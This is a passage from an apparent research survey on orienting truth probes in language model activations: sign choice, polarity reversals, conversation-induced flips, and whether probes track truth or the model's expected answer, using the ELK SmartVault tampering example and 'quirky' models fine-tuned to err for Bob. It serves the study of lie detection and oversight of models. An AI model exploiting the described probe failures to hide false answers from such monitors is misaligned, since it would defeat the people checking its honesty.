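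These experiments don't show that conjunctions would have identified the right sign. Each set of compounds was half true and half false, so a probe would have classified about half of them as true with either sign. Even random probes averaged 55% to 65% accuracy, which suggests that the scoring used the better sign for each test. If so, a direction could reach 75% accuracy on conjunctions even if its sign differed between simple statements and compounds.

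Supervised probes are more informative here because their labels fix the sign before the test. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions about six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols. Every AUROC was above 0.5, so no probe was reversed. Disjunctions were again harder, with noticeably lower scores on three topics.

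Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple statements about cities at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also worked well on conjunctions of two such statements. It did much worse on statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country. A probe trained on a two-city version of this counting task reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version. Compounds used to orient a direction should therefore be short. "Exactly two of the following five statements are true" would break the symmetry between true and false as effectively as "and" does, but there is little reason to expect the direction to work on it.

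In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) plotted the activations of Llama 2 models and found that true and false conjunctions separate at later layers than true and false simple statements. The best layer for reading simple statements may therefore be too early for compound ones. The directions that separate true from false statements often, but not always, aligned across different sets of statements.

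AUROC also doesn't show whether the model has combined the two parts logically. Suppose a compound's score were the average of its parts' scores, as in the last column of the table of clusters. Conjunctions with two true parts would score 3, and all the false ones would score 0 or −3. The AUROC would be 1 for both conjunctions and disjunctions, even though the activations would not distinguish "and" from "or". The mixed compounds would lie halfway between the clusters and would not help determine the sign. So the encouraging results with supervised probes show only that true parts push a compound towards the true end, which is not enough for the argument. The researcher has to check that mixed conjunctions and mixed disjunctions lie on opposite sides of the midpoint. This check also requires no labels, so a failure could be detected without them.

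### What "and" has to mean

A critic can object that the bit that fixes the sign still comes from people. By duality, a correctly oriented probe on a model that uses "and" in the ordinary way produces the same pattern as a reversed probe on a model that uses "and" to mean "or", so we can't distinguish the two cases by logic alone. We rule out the second case by assuming that the model uses "and" as English speakers do, which makes the choice of sign depend on a convention about the word "and" instead of the word "true".

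A known proportion can still depend on someone having known the answers. A four-option exam question has exactly one correct option because its author knew the answer and wrote three wrong ones. In Vicidomini's terms, the knowledge enters when someone writes the texts. Conjunctions of two yes-no questions avoid this problem, since anyone can write all four combinations of answers without knowing the answer to either question.

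The objection is right that some convention has to come from outside, but the convention about "and" is much easier to accept than the assumptions behind the other methods. It doesn't require the model's answers to be right more often than wrong, easy questions to resemble hard ones, or people to be right about the subject. "And" is also one of the most common words in English, and a model that confused it with "or" would make obvious mistakes in ordinary conversation.

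*Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned representations of two-part operators that generalised to new patterns, but failed to form a unified representation of negation. These results give some direct support for using "and", but they are also a reason to write the four conjunctions with the answers "yes" and "no" instead of inserting "not" into the statements.

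The more doubtful assumption is that the model represents the truth of compound statements along the same direction as that of simple ones. A model can process "and" correctly and still represent the truth of a conjunction along a different direction, or only at a later layer. If the compounds' scores along the direction are unrelated to their truth, the sign will be random. If the relationship is the reverse of that for simple statements, the method will clearly favor the wrong sign, and the check with disjunctions won't reveal the error, because their scores would be reversed too.

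Passing the test doesn't prove that a direction represents truth, either. A direction for what a character in the prompt believes could also pass, since a consistent person believes "A and B" only if they believe both A and B. Orienting that direction by logic would correctly identify which end means "believed".

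## How much reported accuracy owes to choosing the sign afterwards

Researchers who report accuracies for unsupervised probes have often used the test labels to choose the sign, instead of any of these methods. They run the probe on a test set and reverse it if it does worse than chance. Some see this as a routine step, since a probe needs a sign before it can be scored. Critics call it hidden supervision, because the same labels are used to choose the sign and to measure accuracy.

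### The better of two labellings

Burns and colleagues adopted this convention "for simplicity" and chose the sign separately for each test set. Each set had 400 questions, except COPA's, which had 200.

Under this convention, even a probe that flips a coin for every question scores above 50% on average. On n questions, its accuracy scatters around 50% with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). Reversing every result below 50% folds the lower half of this bell curve onto the upper half. The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is about 0.8 standard deviations, so the expected score is

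½ + 0.8 × 1/(2√n) = ½ + 0.4/√n

That comes to 52% on 400 questions, 53% on 200 and about 60% on 16.

The gain shrinks quickly as a probe improves. On 400 questions, a probe with a true accuracy of 55% almost never scores below 50%, so the convention adds less than a tenth of a point. On 16 questions, the convention adds about six points, and the probe's expected score of 61% is barely distinguishable from guessing. By this calculation, chance added at most two or three points to any result from 2022.

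The baseline was the model's own answers, which already come with a sign and so gained nothing from choosing it afterwards. Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS's four-point lead over this baseline could be due to chance. They treated the 3,800 test questions as independent, put the standard error at no more than 0.8 points, and found the lead significant at the 0.00001 level. But a standard error measures only scatter, so the test does not account for the choice of sign, which can only raise a score.

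### Why random directions gain more than coin flips

A random direction applies the same weights to every question, so its guesses aren't independent like coin flips. If the resulting scores happen to correlate with truth, the direction will classify most questions correctly or most of them incorrectly. Its accuracy can therefore be far from 50%, however large the test set is.

In the four pairs about cats, spiders, Paris and Rome, truth was the second coordinate, with a variance of 36, and the other property had a variance of 4. Any direction within about 72 degrees of the truth axis gets all four answers right with one sign and all four wrong with the other. About 80% of random directions lie that close, and the rest get two answers right with either sign. Random directions therefore average 90% accuracy when the better sign is chosen afterwards, and 50% when the sign is fixed in advance.

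The same calculation works for larger models under simple assumptions. Suppose truth accounts for a share f of the total variance of the differences within pairs, and the rest is bell-shaped noise spread over many dimensions. On a large test set, the average accuracy of random directions with the better sign is then

½ + arcsin(√f)/π

| Share of variance due to truth | Standard deviation of random directions' accuracies | Average, sign fixed in advance | Average, better sign |
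|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 points | 50% | 53% |
| 10% | 13 points | 50% | 60% |
| 50% | 29 points | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | 42 points | 50% | 90% |

The gain from choosing the better sign depends on the spread of accuracies, whatever causes it. If the accuracies of random directions have a standard deviation of 12 points around 50%, choosing the better sign adds about 0.8 × 12 points, so the expected score is close to 60%. In 2022, CCS averaged 62.1% on RoBERTa and 61.7% on GPT-J. These averages are close enough to 60% that a comparison with random directions, which Burns and colleagues did not report, could have changed how the results looked.

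### What untrained probes score

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger compared trained CCS probes with untrained ones that kept their random starting weights. He chose the sign during evaluation, as in the original experiments. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged 75%. Trained probes did better than expected of lucky random ones, though in Roger's view "not by a huge margin".

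When truth accounts for half the variance, the formula gives an average of 75%. Every accuracy from 0% to 100% is then equally common among random directions, and one in ten would reach 95% with the better sign. A single CCS run with 95% accuracy on such a dataset would therefore be only weak evidence that the training had helped, although ten runs that all scored 95% would be strong evidence. This makes the whole distribution of random scores a better baseline than their average.

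On TruthfulQA with Llama 3, CCS scored 26 points above guessing on single answers, but only about 10 points above random probes, which scored 65%. On disjunctions, random probes scored 55%, only 6 points below CCS. With more than 1,500 questions of each kind, choosing the sign afterwards would have raised the accuracy of coin flips by a few points at most, so most of the random probes' accuracy above 50% must come from the activations.

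Mallen and colleagues built a stricter baseline. They drew ten million random probes, chose each one's sign on easy questions in contexts where the model had learned to answer correctly, and tested the probes on hard questions in contexts where it had learned to answer incorrectly. The signs stayed fixed for the test, so a probe whose sign fit the easy questions by luck could score below 0.5 on the hard ones. Even so, they concluded that reasonably accurate random directions were "somewhat common". Ten million draws also make it possible to estimate how rarely a random direction does as well as a trained probe.

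*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) is about whether models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, not about truth, but it includes a baseline without any choice of sign. Random directions in six models had an average AUROC near 0.5 at every layer. A direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn and their AUROCs add up to one, so the average would be 0.5 even if every direction separated the two kinds of text perfectly. The spread is more informative, and the paper describes it as tight. If the better sign had been chosen for each direction, pure noise would have averaged about 0.53 on the paper's test sets of 100 texts of each kind.

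### A permutation test

Random probes show what a direction can achieve without a search. A permutation test instead keeps the search and makes the labels meaningless, as Vicidomini did by scrambling the labels within the 45 pairs of common facts. The average of 0.588 mentioned earlier is for the highest held-out AUROC over 29 layers. The 95th percentile was 0.664, and none of the 200 repetitions reached the result with the real labels. The usual conservative estimate of the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good by chance, is therefore

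(1 + 0)/(200 + 1) ≈ 0.005

The average of 0.588 with scrambled labels exceeds 0.5 mainly because it comes from the best layer. Vicidomini chose the sign on the training pairs, not the test set, so with scrambled labels the AUROC at any given layer was as likely to fall below 0.5 as above it. With 45 pairs, the AUROC under random labels has a standard deviation of roughly 0.07, and the best of about six unrelated layers would average 0.588. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so 29 layers could easily amount to six independent attempts.

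On the same rough figures, choosing the better sign on the held-out statements would give an accuracy of about 0.556 at one fixed layer, and choosing both the layer and the sign on those statements would give about 0.61. The choice of layer can inflate a score as much as the choice of sign, so a baseline should include both choices if the method does.

### What one bit can and cannot do

Defenders of the convention point out that choosing the sign afterwards cannot turn a poor direction into a good one. A probe that scores 95% after its sign is flipped must already have separated the true answers from the false ones almost perfectly. For a probe that guesses at random, choosing the sign only doubles the chance of reaching any given score above 50%. On 400 questions, a score of 71% is more than eight standard deviations above chance, so doubling the probability of reaching it by luck makes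 no practical difference.

Mallen and colleagues' results support this argument. CCS probes trained on a mixture of all their examples did much worse than those trained on easy ones, even though the researchers used correct labels to choose the sign in both cases.

One of the CCS researchers replied in the comments on Roger's post that going from 75% to 95% accuracy is a large improvement, because it cuts the error rate from 25% to 5%. He also took the random probes' success as further evidence that truth is easy to find in activations, though he doubted that they would do as well on most models and datasets. But he agreed that future work should include them as a baseline.

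The reply is convincing about the direction, but it does not settle whether the method answers questions without supervision. If the sign is picked at random, a probe reported at 95% accuracy is equally likely to score 95% or 5%, so its expected accuracy is 50%, the same as a random direction's. In this sense, all the accuracy above 50% depends on knowing the sign, however good the direction is. Someone who has a few easy questions of the same kind can usually determine the sign. Choosing it afterwards is therefore a reasonable shortcut for measuring how well a strong probe separates true from false on a large test set. It is misleading for weak probes and small test sets, and it cannot show that a user without labels would have got the right answers.

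### One sign for each test set or one for all

The convention uses one bit for each test set, rather than the single bit assumed in its defence. With ten datasets, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose the signs. If researchers also choose the sign separately for each prompt, testing a model with about nine prompts per dataset uses about 90 bits.

Suppose a direction is 80% accurate on five datasets and 20% accurate on five others. Its average accuracy is 80% if the sign is chosen separately for each dataset and 50% if one sign is used for all ten. Random directions also lose most of their advantage over chance when one sign is used for every dataset. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points around 50% and are independent across datasets, they average 60% when the sign is chosen for each of ten datasets, but only 53% when one sign is chosen for all ten. A random direction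 that keeps a high score under a single sign must be correlated with something the datasets have in common.

In their 2022 transfer experiments, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on the others. A probe trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy. They took such results as evidence that models may represent truth in the same way across tasks. But they chose the sign afresh for each test set, so the results show that the same line separates the answers in different tasks, not that the same end of the line means "true" in all of them. Fixing the sign on the training dataset and keeping it for the test sets would test both claims.

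### Practice in 2025 and 2026

A sound evaluation fixes the sign using separate data, reports AUROCs below 0.5 without flipping them, and treats random and trained probes the same way. Recent papers follow these rules to different degrees. Canavan and colleagues still choose the sign with the higher AUROC, citing Burns and colleagues as precedent, but they report random probes beside CCS and the top-component method, so readers can see how much each method improves on a random direction. They also choose the sign this way for supervised probes trained on examples of only one class, so these can be compared with the random probes too.

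*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements generated by language models, trains CCS without labels, then uses training-set labels only to decide whether to reverse its score. Because the test labels play no part in that decision, a wrong choice would produce a bad test result.

Schouten and Bloem report some accuracies below 50%, so they evidently did not choose the better sign on every test set. When they read COPA at the full stop, CCS had a median accuracy of 47%, which choosing the better sign each time would have raised above 50%. One of the lower principal components scored 41% on their city statements, and would have scored 59% with the opposite sign.

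The effect is much larger in one of Vicidomini's experiments. An axis fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on held-out affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. Vicidomini reports the 0.079 without flipping the sign and interprets it as a sign reversal. Choosing the better sign for each set would have raised it to 0.921, and the axis would have appeared to work on both.

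## Whether one sign holds for all statements

Vicidomini's axis ranked affirmative statements almost perfectly and negated ones almost perfectly backwards. Whether the sign comes from labels, anchor statements, the model's own answers or logic, the researcher chooses it on one set of statements and applies it to others. These methods all assume that the same sign is correct for both sets.

On new statements, a truth direction can reverse, which drives its AUROC towards 0, or become uninformative, which leaves its AUROC near 0.5. Papers often describe both outcomes as poor generalisation, but only a reversal is a sign problem. As *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out, an AUROC of 0.000 means perfect separation, so flipping the sign for those statements repairs the probe.

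### Negated statements and comparisons

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark compared statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" with versions containing "not". In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets, so the end that held the true affirmative statements also held the false negated ones. In the middle layers the two directions were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they lined up.

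In the same model, true and false statements also separated in opposite directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", even though neither form contains the word "not". A direction that represents whether the first number is larger would produce this pattern.

Marks and Tegmark explain such cases with two features, one that correlates with truth in both sets of statements and one that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. For the cities, the second feature might be close association. Paris and France are closely associated, both in the true statement "Paris is in France" and in the false statement "Paris is not in France". Text probability follows a similar pattern. The log probability that the largest Llama 2 model assigned to city statements had a correlation with truth of 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for negated ones. If the second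 feature varies more than the first, a search for the direction of greatest variance will find the second.

### The general and the polarity-sensitive direction

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes truth as occupying two dimensions, a general direction and a polarity-sensitive one. True statements lie at the same end of the general direction whether or not they contain a negation, but the true and false ends of the polarity-sensitive direction swap for negated statements.

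Both directions can be built from four averages. Let AT and AF be the average activations of true and false affirmative statements, and NT and NF those of true and false negated ones. Vicidomini first computes a separate truth direction for each polarity:

t_A = AT − AF and t_N = NT − NF

The general direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P are then

t_G ∝ t_A + t_N and t_P ∝ t_A − t_N

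where ∝ means that only the direction matters, not the length. Adding the two keeps what they share, and subtracting keeps what reverses. Vicidomini calls t_P the polarity direction, although it doesn't record whether a statement contains "not". It records whether the statement would be true *without* the "not".

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first general and the second polarity-sensitive, and the second varies more. The averages of the affirmative and the negated statements have already been subtracted.

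| Statement | Truth | Activation | Score along t_A, (1, 2) | Score along t_G, (1, 0) | Score along t_P, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Paris is in Egypt. | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Egypt. | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in France. | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

A researcher who fits a direction to affirmative statements gets the direction (1, 2). The anchor statement "Paris is in France" scores 5 on it, so the researcher concludes that positive means true. That rule is right for both affirmative statements but wrong for both negated ones. More affirmative anchors would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong sign for the negated statements. With the same anchor, the general direction classifies all four statements correctly.

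Vicidomini's results for Qwen2.5-1.5B look much like this table. On the negated statements, where the AUROC of the affirmative axis fell from 0.981 to 0.079, the general direction reached 0.954. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415, which means that they were about 115 degrees apart. (In the example, the cosine is −0.6.)

Schouten and Bloem found a similar structure with their eigenproblem. They gave Llama-2-7b the four versions of each city statement and compared all six pairs of versions. The strongest direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by the truth of the un-negated version, and the third separated them by whether they contained a negation. The three directions were at right angles to each other.

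### What the search finds when polarities are mixed

Calculating the general direction t_G from averages requires a label for every statement. A search without labels can miss t_G even when it covers both polarities, although t_G is the only direction that works for all the statements. Vicidomini ran such a search on pairs of a true and a false statement, some affirmative and some negated. The top component had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with t_G.

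The algebra shows why. Write g for half the sum of t_A and t_N, and p for half their difference, so that t_A = g + p and t_N = g − p. If the differences within affirmative pairs are all close to t_A and those within negated pairs close to t_N, then one pair of each kind contributes

(g + p)(g + p)ᵀ + (g − p)(g − p)ᵀ = 2ggᵀ + 2ppᵀ

to the matrix that determines the axis. When t_A and t_N have the same length, g and p are at right angles, so the top component is simply the longer of the two. The polarity-sensitive part p is longer whenever t_A and t_N are more than 90 degrees apart. With a cosine of −0.415, it accounts for about 2.4 times as much variance as g.

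Neither sign makes the resulting direction correct for all statements. With one sign, (0, 1) in the table classifies the affirmative statements correctly and the negated ones incorrectly. Flipping the sign reverses these results.

Pairing the statements differently avoids the problem. If each pair consists of a statement and its own negation, the differences in the example are

(1, 2) − (−1, 2) = (2, 0) and (−1, −2) − (1, −2) = (−2, 0)

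When a statement is paired with its negation, the polarity-sensitive part is the same in both halves and cancels, leaving only the general direction. Marks and Tegmark built their CCS pairs this way, matching city statements with their negations. The "Yes" and "No" pairs of the original CCS method are similar, because answering "No" denies what answering "Yes" asserts.

### Layers

Poulis and colleagues also tested their layer-by-layer probes for affirmative city statements on the negated versions. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of statement.

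Over the same range, the general direction replaced the polarity-sensitive one as the stronger of the two. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. From layer 16 on, the general direction explained more and the polarity-sensitive one weakened. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage of the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

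Choosing a suitable layer is therefore an easy way to protect against polarity reversal, at least in models of this size. It may not be enough in smaller models, since Vicidomini's reversal occurred at layer 14 of 28, already halfway through the model.

### Subject matter and task

Changing the subject of the statements seems to weaken a direction more often than it reverses it. When Poulis and colleagues moved their city probes from simple statements to counting, the AUROC dropped towards chance, whereas a reversal would have moved it towards 0. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on those with three.

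The truth directions for these tasks also capture little of the variance in activations, so choosing the right sign would still leave a weak signal. At layer 25, the direction fitted to simple city statements captured 17% of the variance in their activations. The figure was about 1% for counting five cities and 0.5% for equations with three operations.

Their results for arithmetic anchors are more encouraging. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the city statements and their negations and conjunctions. Supervised training fixed the probe's sign on the equations, so the high AUROC shows that the same end of the direction meant "true" for both equations and city statements. Arithmetic can therefore work as an anchor for facts if the researcher reads a late enough layer.

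Bao and colleagues also tested their probes trained on simple statements on question answering. The probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones on multiple-choice exam questions and on trivia. On the exam questions, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on those questions. Of the model's trivia answers, 55% were correct, and keeping only those the probe classified as true raised this to 64%. The improvement is modest, but a probe with the opposite sign would have lowered the percentage.

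However, an overall score can hide reversals. On Vicidomini's mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a supervised probe reached an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.638 for the single axis. Vicidomini attributes most of this gap to truth directions that vary with the material. A score of 0.638 could come from an axis that is weak on every subject or from one that is strong on most subjects and reversed on a few. In the table, the affirmative direction has an AUROC of 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones, but 0.75 on all four statements together.

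### Context and instructions

A statement's score can also depend on what comes before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pairs of related sentences, a premise followed by a statement. In one example, the premise describes a picture ("Four children are playing in some water") and the statement says that the children are wet. The paper measured the premise effect, which is the probability that a probe assigns to the statement after the premise, minus the probability it assigns to the statement alone. The effect should be positive if the premise supports the statement and negative if it contradicts it.

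Probes on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters responded to the premises, but they often responded to irrelevant ones too, and their scores sometimes moved in the wrong direction. If a statement crosses to the other side after an informative premise, the probe has responded to a change in what one should believe about the statement, and its sign has not reversed. An irrelevant premise that shifts scores makes the probe less reliable, but the sign reverses only if true and false statements switch sides.

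Adding an instruction to the prompt can rotate the truth direction without reversing it. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the instruction. Probes trained on the bare statements lost much of their accuracy at some layers. Different wordings of the instruction gave closely aligned directions, so a sign chosen with one wording should hold with another.

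Conversation format can also reduce how well the direction generalizes. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that it transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones with an earlier lie. By contrast, Bao and colleagues put incorrect worked examples before exam questions and found almost the same probe performance as with correct examples.

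### Reversals during a conversation

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* reports the clearest reversals outside negation. It trains a supervised probe on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using general questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. For each question, it subtracts the probe's score for the incorrect answer from the score for the correct one, then sums the differences. The sign holds overall if this total, called the margin, is positive, and has reversed if it is negative.

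They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The margin on new general questions became negative. The same thing happened in Qwen3, a model from another developer.

To get a more robust direction, the researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day prompts included. They then replayed a written conversation in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive throughout on general questions but turned negative on questions about chakras. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on the general science questions was still 95%.

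So one conversation can contain statements that need opposite signs at the same moment. Checking the sign in the middle of such a conversation with "Can sound travel through a vacuum?" will not reveal the problem. The sign can also change quickly. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin swung back and forth with each turn. It moved much less after stories that were plainly fiction.

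CCS was less robust than the supervised probe. Many of the 70 runs that had worked well on general questions without a conversation scored below chance when general questions followed a conversation.

An accuracy slightly below 50% is not enough to show a reversal. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports accuracies between 48% and 54% for two kinds of probe in the first ten layers of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, whether the prompt was truthful, neutral or deceptive. Flipping the sign at layer 7, where accuracy was lowest, would raise it by less than four points and leave it close to guessing.

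### Larger models and more varied data

Defenders of a universal truth direction can reply that reversals are caused by small models and narrow training data. Bao and colleagues have the most direct evidence on model size. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success.

| Model | Topics on which the sign carried over to negated statements |
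|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Success in this sense shows only that the direction has not reversed, since an AUROC of 0.55 would count. The trend still fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that "larger than" and "smaller than" pointed in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but shared one direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

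Varied training data help too. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city statements to the affirmative ones, their probes became better at negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. CCS probes and supervised probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on affirmative vocabulary statements in the two larger models. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports that, for probes trained on more than 40 datasets, adding different datasets mattered more than adding examples. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other four but did poorly on some forms of lying. A probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best specialised probe.

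This is good evidence that a direction with a stable sign often exists. It is weaker evidence that one can find that direction without labels, because most of these probes were supervised and used thousands of labels, whereas choosing a sign takes only one bit of information. Varied data can even harm unsupervised methods, as Vicidomini's mixed pairs show.

Using a larger model doesn't prevent every kind of reversal either. In the chakra and consciousness conversations, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model showed little change, while the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models reversed. The small model may have been worse at using the context. A model that adapts better to a conversation may have a truth direction that is more stable across wordings but less stable across contexts.

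### How many bits, and how to notice a reversal

Suppose that a direction has accuracy a on every group of statements when each group gets its own best sign, and that a share s of the statements belongs to groups where the sign is reversed. With one sign for all of them,

accuracy − ½ = (a − ½)(1 − 2s)

If a is 90% and a tenth of the statements are reversed, accuracy falls to 82%, which may be tolerable. If half are reversed, accuracy is 50% with either sign, so using one bit to choose the sign doesn't help.

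If k groups of statements have unrelated signs, the researcher needs k bits to set them. If each of ten groups has a 5% risk of the wrong sign, there is a 40% chance that at least one group is wrong. For a direction with 80% accuracy, keeping the total risk below 5% takes about 15 labels per group, or 150 in all, compared with five to seven for a single sign. With that many labels, a supervised probe becomes a serious alternative. The researcher also has to know which group each statement belongs to, which can be hard to tell from keywords alone. For example, "Paris lies outside France" is a denial but doesn't contain the word "not".

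Logic can sometimes supply the extra bits. To check a direction for polarity reversal, one can subtract the score of "Paris is in Egypt" from that of "Paris is in France", and do the same with the negated versions. Whichever country is right, the two differences should have opposite signs. In the table, they are 10 and 6 along the affirmative direction, which shows a reversal, and 2 and −2 along the general direction. The product of the two differences, averaged over many facts, is negative if the sign holds, positive if it has reversed, and close to zero if the direction is uninformative for either polarity. This test requires no labels, so one bit from outside is still enough to fix the sign for both affirmative and negated statements.

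A similar check works for conversations. For each of a set of questions, the researcher measures the difference between two answers' scores, first in an empty prompt and then later in the conversation. If most of the differences change sign, the direction has reversed relative to the empty prompt. The questions must be about the conversation's topic, since the differences for general questions may keep their sign. The correct answers must not depend on anything said in the conversation.

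*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that the Mahalanobis cosine, a form of cosine similarity, between two probe directions predicts how well a probe trained on one dataset will do on another. For supervised probes, a negative cosine would suggest that the direction reverses on the other dataset. For directions found without labels, the sign of the cosine is as arbitrary as the signs of the directions, so only its size is informative. A size near zero can indicate that a direction will be useless on the new statements, but the size can't show whether the direction will be reversed on them.

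When labels are available, researchers should compute a separate AUROC for each polarity, subject and context. With ten true and ten false statements, a useless direction's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a value of 0.08 is clear evidence of a reversal, while 0.4 could easily be chance. Repeating the fit also helps with borderline values. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that repeated training runs in one experiment gave results on both sides of 0.5, and warns against concluding anything from a single value below chance.

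## Whether a sign fixed on honest answers tracks truth or the expected answer

People want truth probes mainly for questions a model may answer falsely. But they usually have to fit and orient a probe on questions they can check, which the model tends to answer truthfully. On such examples, the labels "this statement is true" and "this is what the model will say" agree, so the known answers can't be used to tell whether a direction represents truth or the expected answer. The two interpretations differ only when the model answers falsely, and then they can require opposite signs. *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses the term "perfect aliasing" for cases like this, where two candidate labels agree on every example in the fitting data.

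### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this problem before CCS, using the example of the SmartVault, an imaginary vault in which an AI system protects a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted picture looks good. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict that picture, the system must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a "reporter", a second output that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

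The natural way to train a reporter is on simple scenarios in which people are sure what happened. One possible reporter, the direct translator, puts what the system represents about the diamond into human terms. Another, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. In the simple scenarios the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. After tampering that no person could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. Mistakes in the training labels favor the human simulator, which reproduces them and so gets the lower loss.

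A truth probe is a very simple reporter. The main alternative to truth that it might track is usually the model's expected answer rather than a person's belief, but both match the truth wherever someone has checked.

### A direction that mixes truth with the expected answer

The example with affirmative and negated statements also applies to honest and dishonest contexts if the second number records whether the model is about to call the statement true. In honest contexts, true statements are at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so an unsupervised search finds the direction (1, 2), and every honest anchor statement is consistent with positive meaning true. In a dishonest context, a true statement is at (1, −2) and scores −3, so it is classified as false.

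If the two numbers had sizes 2 and 1 instead, the search would find (2, 1). A true statement in a dishonest context would then score 4 − 1 = 3, so the sign would still be correct. In this example, the outcome depends on whether truth or the expected answer varies more, which we can't determine from honest examples alone. The expected answer may become more prominent in later layers, since the model has to produce it at the end.

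### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models to test whether a probe follows truth or output. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, giving 96 quirky models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 34 = 56 and rejects 12 + 34 = 46. He judges product reviews by whether they contain certain positive words.

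In the main test, the researchers fitted and oriented probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. They measured the share of the performance gap that a probe recovered:

share = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor and ceiling are both AUROCs measured against the correct answers. The floor is for a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is for a probe trained with correct labels in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The AUROCs in the last column are calculated from these averages.

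| Probe | Fitted on | Share recovered | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best supervised probe | Alice's easy questions | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Top-component method | Alice's easy questions | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Top-component method | All questions | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS | All questions | 0.15 | 0.58 |

On average, then, signs fixed on easy, truthful answers still pointed the right way when the questions were harder and the model answered wrongly.

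The last two rows show the unsupervised methods used as intended, on every available question, including those nobody can label. They did much worse even though the correct labels determined the sign, so the search must have found poorer directions. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and the top-component method gain nothing directly from being unsupervised. The methods' advantage is that they rarely follow the model's output in Bob's contexts.

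The wording of the prompt can evidently also make truth easier for an unsupervised method to find. With at least ten varied templates per dataset, the share recovered by both unsupervised methods on Mistral 7B fell to about zero, even when the probes were fitted on Alice's easy questions. Ending each varied prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised it to 0.52 for CCS and 0.64 for the top-component method. With this ending, the top-component method reached 0.67 when fitted on all questions.

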